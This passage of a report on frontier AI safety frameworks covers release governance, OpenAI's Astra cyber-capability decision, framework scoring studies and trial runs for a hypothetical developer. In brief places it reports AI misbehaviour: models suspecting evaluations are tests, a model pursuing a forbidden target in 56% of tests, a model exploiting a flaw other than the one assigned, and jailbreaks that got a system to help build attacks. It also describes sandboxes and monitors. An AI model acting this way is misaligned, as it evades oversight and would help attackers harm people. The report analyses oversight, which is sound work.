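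This document is complete and useful as a risk report, even though its conclusion is unwelcome. It fails as a safety case for selling L3 to the public because it concludes that the risk is too high. Larkspur would have to strengthen the safeguards, choose a narrower use or not release the model. A safety case would also have to show that the four claims cover every important route from L3 to a water-supply attack. That is hard to establish, and the writer of a risk report can instead state the possible gaps as a limitation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

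### Letting other people attack the argument

The people who wrote Larkspur's four claims would find it hard to notice if a fifth were missing. Anthropic has an internal Stress-Testing Team to look for such gaps. Before publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed some passages that were commercially sensitive or could have helped people misuse the model. It gave the full text to the team and to its technical employees more broadly, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

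Outsiders without that access can criticise only what the company publishes. Anthropic even withheld the title of one appendix from the contents list of its February 2026 risk report. METR, by contrast, had access to five redacted passages when it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, in which he found much new and "rather alarming" information that Anthropic had no duty to disclose. His approval depends on Anthropic not quietly leaving out the worst, which he can't check.

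Larkspur could give one capable employee the complete data and two weeks to write the best case against release, and require the chief executive to answer it in writing. The written answer is the important part, because otherwise an executive can read a strong objection, feel uneasy and approve the release without responding to it.

### Who can say no

The table compares the people and bodies involved at three developers.

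| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | Not named |
| Decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Can stop or delay a release from above | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing | Not named |

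OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose conditions or improvements, but it cannot stop a release itself. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's board committee has used some of its power over releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had often asked for more information before its final review. Two delays are modest evidence, but they show that someone above the chief executive has occasionally slowed a release.

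*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an earlier Google framework that gave three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Google's current framework names none. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google began testing more often and sped up its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. It would help to know which council approved such a plan, since outsiders can't judge the independence of an unnamed committee.

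At Larkspur, the chief executive decides on releases and nobody can overrule her. The simplest fix would be to let one named director postpone any release by thirty days, provided the director gives reasons in writing. A director is more likely to use a power to delay than a power to forbid, because a mistaken veto could end the product, while a delay would only set it back by a month.

Whoever approves a release should also record the terms of the approval. Larkspur's record needs the exact version of L3, the customers who may use it, the safeguards that must be running, the date the approval expires and the events that would reopen the decision. Suppose the company approves L3 for forty vetted security firms on condition that the filters are on. If an engineer switches the filters off six weeks later to fix a fault, the engineer can see from the record that the approval no longer holds.

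### Reviews before staff use and before release

Larkspur decided whether to release L3 to customers after its engineers had used it for six weeks. OpenAI's recent guidance calls for decisions before both internal use and customer release, and before some training. In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said a safety case for a training run should cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to formalize these practices.

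OpenAI's guide of 18 November requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. Models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that one has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Operators can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

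One review can't replace another because the dangers differ. While L3 is in training, Larkspur needs to know whether the model can escape its sandbox. Once engineers use L3, it has access to the company's code and perhaps its passwords, so Larkspur needs to know how it behaves when given real permissions and a difficult task. The company learns little about that from filters against water-supply attacks, which become important when strangers start sending requests.

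Astra went through an early form of the internal review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" evaluation of alignment, meaning that staff could not use the model until it passed. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

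OpenAI gives the counts behind a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it released later in September. Monitors raised 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement on a rare problem, but models sometimes appear to suspect that the simulation is a test. Astra's reasoning contained signs of this almost 9% of the time on that set of tasks, compared with less than 1% in the original work. OpenAI found about the same improvement for GPT-6 Sol after removing tasks where any of the models had voiced this suspicion. It treats the method mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, since customers use the models differently.

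### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI announced the finding and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

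The company had held back a large training run for future versions of Astra while it tightened security, and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included information about the benchmark's flaws, partly because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by exploiting a different published flaw from its training data. The company therefore rebuilt the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge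 cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from limited access to full control within 12 hours.

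Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that two successes in its own laboratory didn't amount to "many hardened" systems. It chose the more cautious reading, although this required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The threshold's wording didn't require that choice, so the decision is some of the better evidence that a framework can influence a company against its short-term interest.

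### The safeguards, and what 91.5% measures

The most prominent safeguard figure in the 1 September announcement was that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the tests "cyber jailbreak evaluations" there (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) but did not explain how it had chosen the prompts. It explained in the system card two days later that attacker models had written them specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to do badly, and the gap exaggerates how much safer Astra is in general. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attackers.

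The figure also covers the model alone, without the classifiers, account checks and other protections that surround it in the product. If refusals were the only barrier, an 8.5% failure rate would be alarming, because an attacker would have an even chance of success within about eight tries, assuming each try were independent. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol, which it rates High and not Critical, with a score of 79.8% on the same test, so the refusal rate alone clearly didn't decide either release.

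Tests of the whole system were more reassuring. The four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop attacks. OpenAI added defences against them and was still testing those defences when it published the system card.

Limits on access probably accounted for much of the remaining reduction in risk. Ordinary users got Astra with its strictest cyber protections. A small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For people in the programme, safety therefore depends much less on refusals and much more on whether OpenAI has vetted the right people and whether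 anyone can take over their accounts, so members have to turn on extra account security. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to assess the danger that Astra might attack something on its own. The test offered models a tempting but forbidden target while they worked on very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task, but it reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

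### What "sufficiently minimize" meant

OpenAI's framework allows a release when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but nobody outside the company can say exactly what that required of Astra. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, probably exist for any model of this type. It aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, and to notice and respond when someone does. Based on the public documents, "sufficiently" seems to have meant that misuse would be difficult and that the company would probably catch it. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't specify a level of risk. A well-funded state might easily manage the effort, and OpenAI includes well-resourced attackers in its threat model.

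OpenAI's rule about halting development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level also applied to Astra. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting its rules in August. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new requirements and let the rest continue. This followed the rule if the new requirements were the safeguards it calls for, but if they were stopgaps, OpenAI should have stopped all the work. The August announcement doesn't make clear which they were. In either case, OpenAI was setting the requirements while the first model that had to meet them was waiting for release.

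Outsiders could check some parts of the decision much better than others.

| Question | What OpenAI published | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Was Astra at the Critical level? | Benchmark scores, a description of the expert tests, Irregular's results | Which browser and operating system Astra broke into, and how |
| Did the safeguards work? | Refusal rates with margins of error, results from SecureBio, a summary of the private firms' tests | The full Safeguards Report and the pass mark for each safeguard |
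| Was the residual risk acceptable? | The conclusion that it was | Any estimate of the risk, or the most that OpenAI would have accepted |
| Did anyone object? | That the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the leadership decided | The group's reasoning and any disagreement |

Some of this secrecy is justified. Naming the browser before its makers had fixed the flaws would have helped attackers, and so would publishing a detailed description of the safeguards. That doesn't justify withholding the pass marks or the residual risk. An attacker would gain little from learning that OpenAI would have delayed Astra if the model had refused fewer than, say, 90% of the test prompts, or that the company put the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack below some figure. With those numbers, outsiders could at least tell whether Astra passed easily or barely, and whether the next model is held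 to the same standard.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The people deciding on 3 September needed that caveat at least as much as later readers did, but the public record doesn't show whether they had it. Outside assessors working inside the company might have been able to find out, but OpenAI didn't announce its first such arrangements until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

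## Reviewing a framework on paper

Outsiders could check little of OpenAI's reasoning about Astra, but they could read the rules OpenAI had promised to follow. A review on paper examines only a framework's written rules. A company can do one before its first assessment, when mistakes are easiest to fix, and a critic can do one without access to models or staff. Such a review can show that a framework is incomplete or ambiguous, but not whether the company follows it.

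### How to check the text

Suppose Larkspur gives its framework to a lawyer and an engineer who had no part in writing it. They first look for missing parts, using METR's nine elements, the legal requirements and rivals' frameworks as checklists. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compared OpenAI's framework with those of its rivals. It suggests that OpenAI's security section state which attackers the company does and doesn't expect to withstand, as Anthropic's policy does. The lawyer and engineer find that Larkspur's framework has no procedure for noticing a danger that isn't already on its list.

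Next they check whether people can apply the terms. Each reader separately writes down what would count as meeting each requirement. They agree about "twenty of forty practice break-ins, with ten attempts at each" but not about "security that would stop most attackers". The lawyer has criminals in mind and the engineer includes foreign intelligence services, so Larkspur has to name the attackers.

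Reviewers then check that the framework specifies an action for every possible test result. Larkspur has rules for high and low scores but none for when a broken tool makes a score unusable. A cautious default would be to apply the stricter safeguards until testers can repeat the test. Reviewers also check words such as "may", because a sentence isn't a commitment if the company could do nothing and still comply.

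Every decision also needs a named person or position responsible for it. Larkspur's chief executive decides on releases, but nobody is assigned to decide whether an update is similar enough to an earlier model to skip the full assessment. In practice, the product team would probably decide.

The last check is whether the company records changes to its rules. Larkspur now applies its stricter rules to models that complete twelve or more break-ins, down from sixteen. Its log should give the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change, who approved it, and any past decision that would have been different under the new rule. The only such decision here is for L3 Lite, which completed fifteen break-ins and so was not subject to the stricter rules. Listing these decisions matters most when a company loosens a rule, because the list shows which models would have faced weaker requirements.

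### Twelve frameworks and 780 judgements

Stelling and colleagues reviewed the twelve frameworks that METR had compared, but in far more detail. They turned the four parts of Campos and colleagues' scheme into 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states a risk tolerance for every risk. They scored every framework on every criterion, making 780 judgements. A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the matter, 50% that it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% that its text could hardly be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total.

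| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
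| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve had published. That score is 54%, which is three times the median but only about halfway to the benchmark.

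The gap between the median and the best combined score is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt good governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the best combined score is only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding risks they hadn't already thought of, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed one as a probability combined with a severity. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

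Independent checks were also scarce. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive dedicated to risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model.

Some of the best provisions came from companies with less capable models. For example, G42 has a formal risk committee, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders could copy these provisions, but a company may find it easier to make demanding promises about models it doesn't expect to build soon.

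### How far to trust the scores

The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company will score badly if it publishes little, and good writing may earn a careless company a high score. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

The scores also depend more on whether a provision exists than on how good it is. Larkspur's requirement that filters stop 99 in 100 attack requests would probably earn it a higher score for numerical targets than any of the twelve companies received, but the requirement turned out to be too weak for L3.

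Every step of the scoring requires judgement. One researcher first scored three of the parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This process makes the scoring more consistent, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than two teams scoring separately would be, because the reviewers started from someone else's scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 judgements, so a reader who disagrees can find exactly where.

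The ranking also depends on how the parts are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because of its governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%.

The benchmark comes from SaferAI, which carried out the study, and three of the study's six authors helped write it. They call it aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company does a third of what is feasible. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. G42 has the top or joint top score on several governance criteria, so the 75% in the table partly reflects a text that the graders' organisation helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a second benchmark from people with no such ties would be valuable.

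The results are also ageing. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement to "we may notify", and removed specific capability thresholds from the February draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

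Google had defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates. The September 2025 version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". Google had also said that it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, but changed this to say that it "may" do so.

Such changes aren't necessarily bad, since a company may have discovered that a threshold was in the wrong place, or improved its practice while shortening its document. But if it doesn't explain the changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or weakened its commitments. OpenAI's framework has a change log, and when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, it told readers which of its other policies would cover the risk.

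A paper review should record whether the company explained a change and, separately, whether the new rule protects people less, because a published explanation doesn't establish that the change was wise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had explained its decision at length, but one reviewer still thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

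### Do the graders agree?

Attempts to grade frameworks date back to at least 2024, when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F. They didn't apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues built on the rubric but found criteria such as "robustness" too general for a company to know what to change, which is partly why they used 65 criteria.

The Future of Life Institute instead collects evidence on nine companies and asks a panel of seven experts for letter grades. It doesn't fix how much each consideration should count, and not every expert grades every subject. For safety frameworks, the summer 2026 grades were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI.

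These five companies rank in the same order as in Stelling and colleagues, except that Google and Meta change places. Those two were less than a point apart in the earlier study, so the difference means little. AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard, put them much further apart, giving Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on risk modelling and marked Google down for discretionary wording, while the other two scorecards also consider factors such as published research.

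The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent reviews would be, because the Future of Life Institute graded separately but took its four indicators for this subject from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's panel also saw newer documents, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave some credit for things outside the frameworks' text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but both received a D-, just below xAI's grade, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

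The specific criticisms are more useful than the ranks because readers can confirm them in the frameworks themselves, whichever scoring system they prefer. Both groups found that companies seldom give numerical thresholds, that independent oversight is weak and that Google doesn't make clear who decides. A difference of a few percentage points or a third of a letter grade is too small to justify choosing one company over another.

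### Do frameworks imply too much confidence?

A company could satisfy most of these graders and still miss the danger that matters. This worry is central to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with extinction risk from AI, published the essay, but the views are the writers' own. They examined five frameworks, all of which have since changed.

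They argue that a framework guards against a list of dangers, and that nobody has shown the list to be complete. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but companies write as though a model that scores below a threshold really is below it. Google, for example, described measures for models "reaching" a critical level, but it could know only which models it had assessed as reaching one. A company that keeps building stronger models under such rules is assuming that the risk it has missed is small.

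In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unexamined, but said it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is low. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when that total exceeds the expected benefits.

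A defender of the frameworks can answer that any estimate of the probability of unknown dangers would rest on almost no evidence. Estimates from SaferAI's experts and simulated experts differed more than tenfold in places, even for ransomware, a familiar crime. A company could appear rigorous by publishing a reassuringly low number. The existing rules, though imperfect, have produced real protections. Anthropic says its policy showed that its stronger safeguards were feasible and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. A company can also allow for unreliable tests without estimating a probability, by applying safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model is over the threshold.

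This is a good defence of having frameworks, and the rule about doubtful results deals with much of the worry about tests. The rule doesn't help with dangers that aren't on the list, because there are no tests for them that could give a doubtful result. Collman and colleagues also anticipated the point about numbers. They think a company should publish even a guess, so that others can criticise it and the company can improve it.

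They go further and say that an honest estimate would show that continued scaling is reckless. This conclusion depends on their views about superintelligence, but a reader who rejects it can still accept their criticism of the documents. The criticism applies most strongly to a rule like Google's, under which any model below the listed levels is acceptable.

Larkspur could partly allow for dangers it hasn't listed by reserving half of its risk tolerance for them. In the original water-supply calculation, the safeguards would then have to stop 99.5% of attempts instead of 99%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but critics could see it and argue for a different share.

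### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyberattack ability. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon cited one row of a table in accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53.

In that row, OpenAI lists the safeguards that a model at the High level requires. One entry calls for protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no other condition. In the neighbouring column, on dangers, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

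According to the Midas Project, the High rating alone made the misalignment safeguards compulsory, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

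In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that indirect tests and expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

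The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, because the disputed entry is in the column that specifies what OpenAI must do and doesn't mention autonomy. But the text gives OpenAI some support. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes a safeguards report on misalignment for models that are also High in a main category, so it clearly had the combination of autonomy and a High rating in mind.

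OpenAI's position is also questionable on its own reading of the framework, because the company admits that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy. According to the system card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That falls short of the framework's definition, under which a model must be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack undirected, deceiving people where necessary, but it makes it harder to say confidently that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

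OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Under the stricter reading, it would probably have had to improve the monitoring or limit internal use.

OpenAI faced a public accusation and possible fines of millions of dollars. California's Attorney General would have to interpret the row before deciding whether OpenAI had violated it. The office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little and lets companies change their plans as needed.

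OpenAI could have avoided the argument by writing "if the model also has long-range autonomy" in the safeguards column, naming the test for autonomy, and stating what happens when the result is unclear. OpenAI published the row in April 2025, almost ten months before the release. A reviewer who traced each threshold to its action during that time would have had to ask whether the safeguard depended on autonomy, and OpenAI could have answered before it had a model waiting to be released.

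## Trial runs of a framework

A careful reader could have found the missing condition in OpenAI's table, but a developer has to use its framework to learn whether its staff will finish an assessment on time, notice a mistake in the evidence and agree about the result. It can begin with trial runs, in which staff apply the framework but no release depends on the result.

The table lists five trials that Larkspur could run. The costs are guesses for a company of its size.

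| Trial | What it can reveal | Cost | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal on an invented model | Missing rules, unclear responsibilities, delays | A week to write the evidence, then two days for ten people | The group gets stuck, or nobody knows who decides |
| Rerun on earlier models | Whether the rules would have led to sensible decisions | Several weeks for three or four people, plus storage of old models | The framework clears a model that later proved dangerous, or holds back harmless ones |
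| Parallel run beside a real decision | Whether the framework works with real evidence and a real deadline | Nearly as much as a second assessment | The result arrives after the launch, or differs from the official one and nobody can explain why |
| Planted errors | How often assessors notice faulty evidence | One or two weeks to write convincing errors, plus the assessors' time | Assessors approve a file with a serious error in it |
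| Repeat assessment by separate teams | Whether the result depends on who does the work | A full assessment for each extra team | Teams reach different results from the same evidence |

### Rehearsals

Larkspur's head of testing invents a model called L9 and writes a file of evidence about it that includes some deliberate problems. On the first morning, the group learns that L9 completed ten of the forty practice break-ins, fewer than the twelve that trigger stricter safeguards. At noon, an engineer reports that a tool crashed during six of the failed attempts. The framework now has a rule for this, so the group applies the stricter safeguards until testers can repeat the tests. In the afternoon, the sales team announces that a customer expects access on Monday. Several people want to postpone the release, but the only director with the power to do so is on a long flight, and the framework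 doesn't name a deputy.

Larkspur can fix that gap in a minute, whereas discovering it the night before a real launch could cause serious problems. But a rehearsal can't show whether twelve is the right number, because the head of testing made up the scores. It is also weak evidence of how people will behave under commercial pressure, since no one loses a sale if L9 is held back.

A developer can also rehearse on a model it has already released. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a report on whether its deployed models might act against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the work as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and published the report with one review by Anthropic staff and another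 by METR. According to the full document (Anthropic, 2025), the main draft was finished on 20 August and parts of it were then changed in response to the reviews. Anthropic had also asked the reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

This may be the closest a frontier developer has come to publishing a trial run. Anthropic practised writing a risk report, having others criticise it and deciding what to redact, about four months before the first regular report was due. However, nobody knew the true level of risk, so the exercise couldn't show whether the "very low" rating was correct. It also covered only one threat rather than the whole framework.

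### Reruns on earlier models

To test whether its rules lead to the right decisions, Larkspur needs cases where it knows what happened later. It can remove the models' names from the evidence that existed when it released L1 and L2, give that evidence to assessors, and ask them what the current framework would have required. People who remember how the releases went shouldn't take part.

The fact that neither model caused a disaster is weak evidence for any framework. Larkspur can learn more from smaller outcomes, such as whether customers later got round safeguards that the assessors would have accepted, or whether later testers got the same model to do much more. Suppose L2 completed six break-ins at its release and eleven six months later, with better tools. That is a gain of five, while Larkspur's current rules allow for a gain of three over the same period. If L2 is typical, the stricter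 rules should begin at about ten break-ins instead of twelve. One model is weak evidence for moving a threshold, but it is better than the guess used to set the original margin.

Reruns can easily make a framework look better than it is, because the people who wrote the rules knew about L1 and L2 and probably wrote them with those models' problems in mind. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. He thinks having an answer to all eight would mean much only if the company had not designed its defences around them. Larkspur could withhold the records of one or two old models from the framework's writers and use them only for the test.

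*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), reports a small retrospective trial on two existing systems, neither of them a frontier model. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, had designed a procedure in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from executives to users and grades each stage of a system's development on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Two of them tried it on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned, and a system for allocating housing help, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

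The first trial showed that the procedure lacked questions for certain roles and stages of development, and the researchers added them before starting on the second system. They also found that executives at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. At the housing agency, one intended user of the system had no way to learn how it was affecting people who needed homes.

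The trial also showed why looking back is difficult. Staff had left both projects, three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one participant struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Larkspur will have the same trouble in a rerun unless it writes down its reasons at each release.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and it is weak in several ways. The assessors were testing their own procedure. They interviewed people but didn't collect data, performance records or documentation, so they hardly tested the half of the procedure that grades a system's results. They also didn't check whether an ordinary review would have found the same problems. One of the six outside experts they consulted thought the procedure would suit general-purpose AI less well. Even a trial this small is unusual, though. An earlier review cited by the researchers found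 that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they worked in practice.

### Parallel runs

Unlike rehearsals and reruns, a parallel run has a real deadline. Larkspur uses its old rules to decide whether to release L4, while a second group applies the revised framework to the same model. The second group seals its result until the chief executive has decided, so that neither group can copy the other.

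If the official assessment takes three weeks and the parallel one takes five, the revised framework isn't usable yet, however good its conclusions are, because managers would be tempted to launch before the assessment was finished. If both groups finish on time and approve L4, Larkspur learns that the framework is workable but little about whether it is right. It would learn more from a disagreement. If the second group would have held L4 back because the filters had failed against persistent attackers, Larkspur can find out whether the official group missed this or considered it and judged it acceptable.

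The seal needs an exception. If the second group finds that L4 can shut off a city's water and that the official group has missed it, staying silent to protect the trial would be indefensible. Larkspur should decide beforehand which findings the group must report at once, and accept that such a report ends the trial.

The two groups could save money by sharing one set of test results, but the trial would miss any fault in the tests. Even a full parallel run gives Larkspur only one comparison per release, so at three releases a year it would need almost seven years to collect twenty. Planted errors and repeat assessments can provide larger samples much sooner.

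### Planted errors

To measure how well its assessors check evidence, Larkspur plants twenty errors in several old assessment files. One file gives the filters' failure rate as 0.125% instead of 1.25%. Another presents a score from a single attempt at each break-in as the result of ten attempts. A third describes monitoring as active although the attached log stops in March.

The assessors find seventeen of the twenty planted errors, or 85%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. At the lower end, they would miss more than a third of serious errors. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 90%, they would have to find all of 29 planted errors. The same calculation applies to a model's run of failures. SaferAI's reviewer caught all three falsified probabilities, but the true rate could still be as low as 29%.

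The three errors that Larkspur's assessors missed may matter more than the total. If all three described a safeguard as running when it was off, the assessors are good at arithmetic but poor at checking whether the file matches reality. Larkspur should then plant more errors like these, because three or four aren't enough to measure a weakness that could invalidate the whole assessment.

Larkspur also has to count false alarms, because an assessor who objects to every claim will find all twenty errors without distinguishing them from the sound claims. If the files also contain eighty sound claims and the assessors wrongly object to thirty of them, staff will soon stop taking objections seriously.

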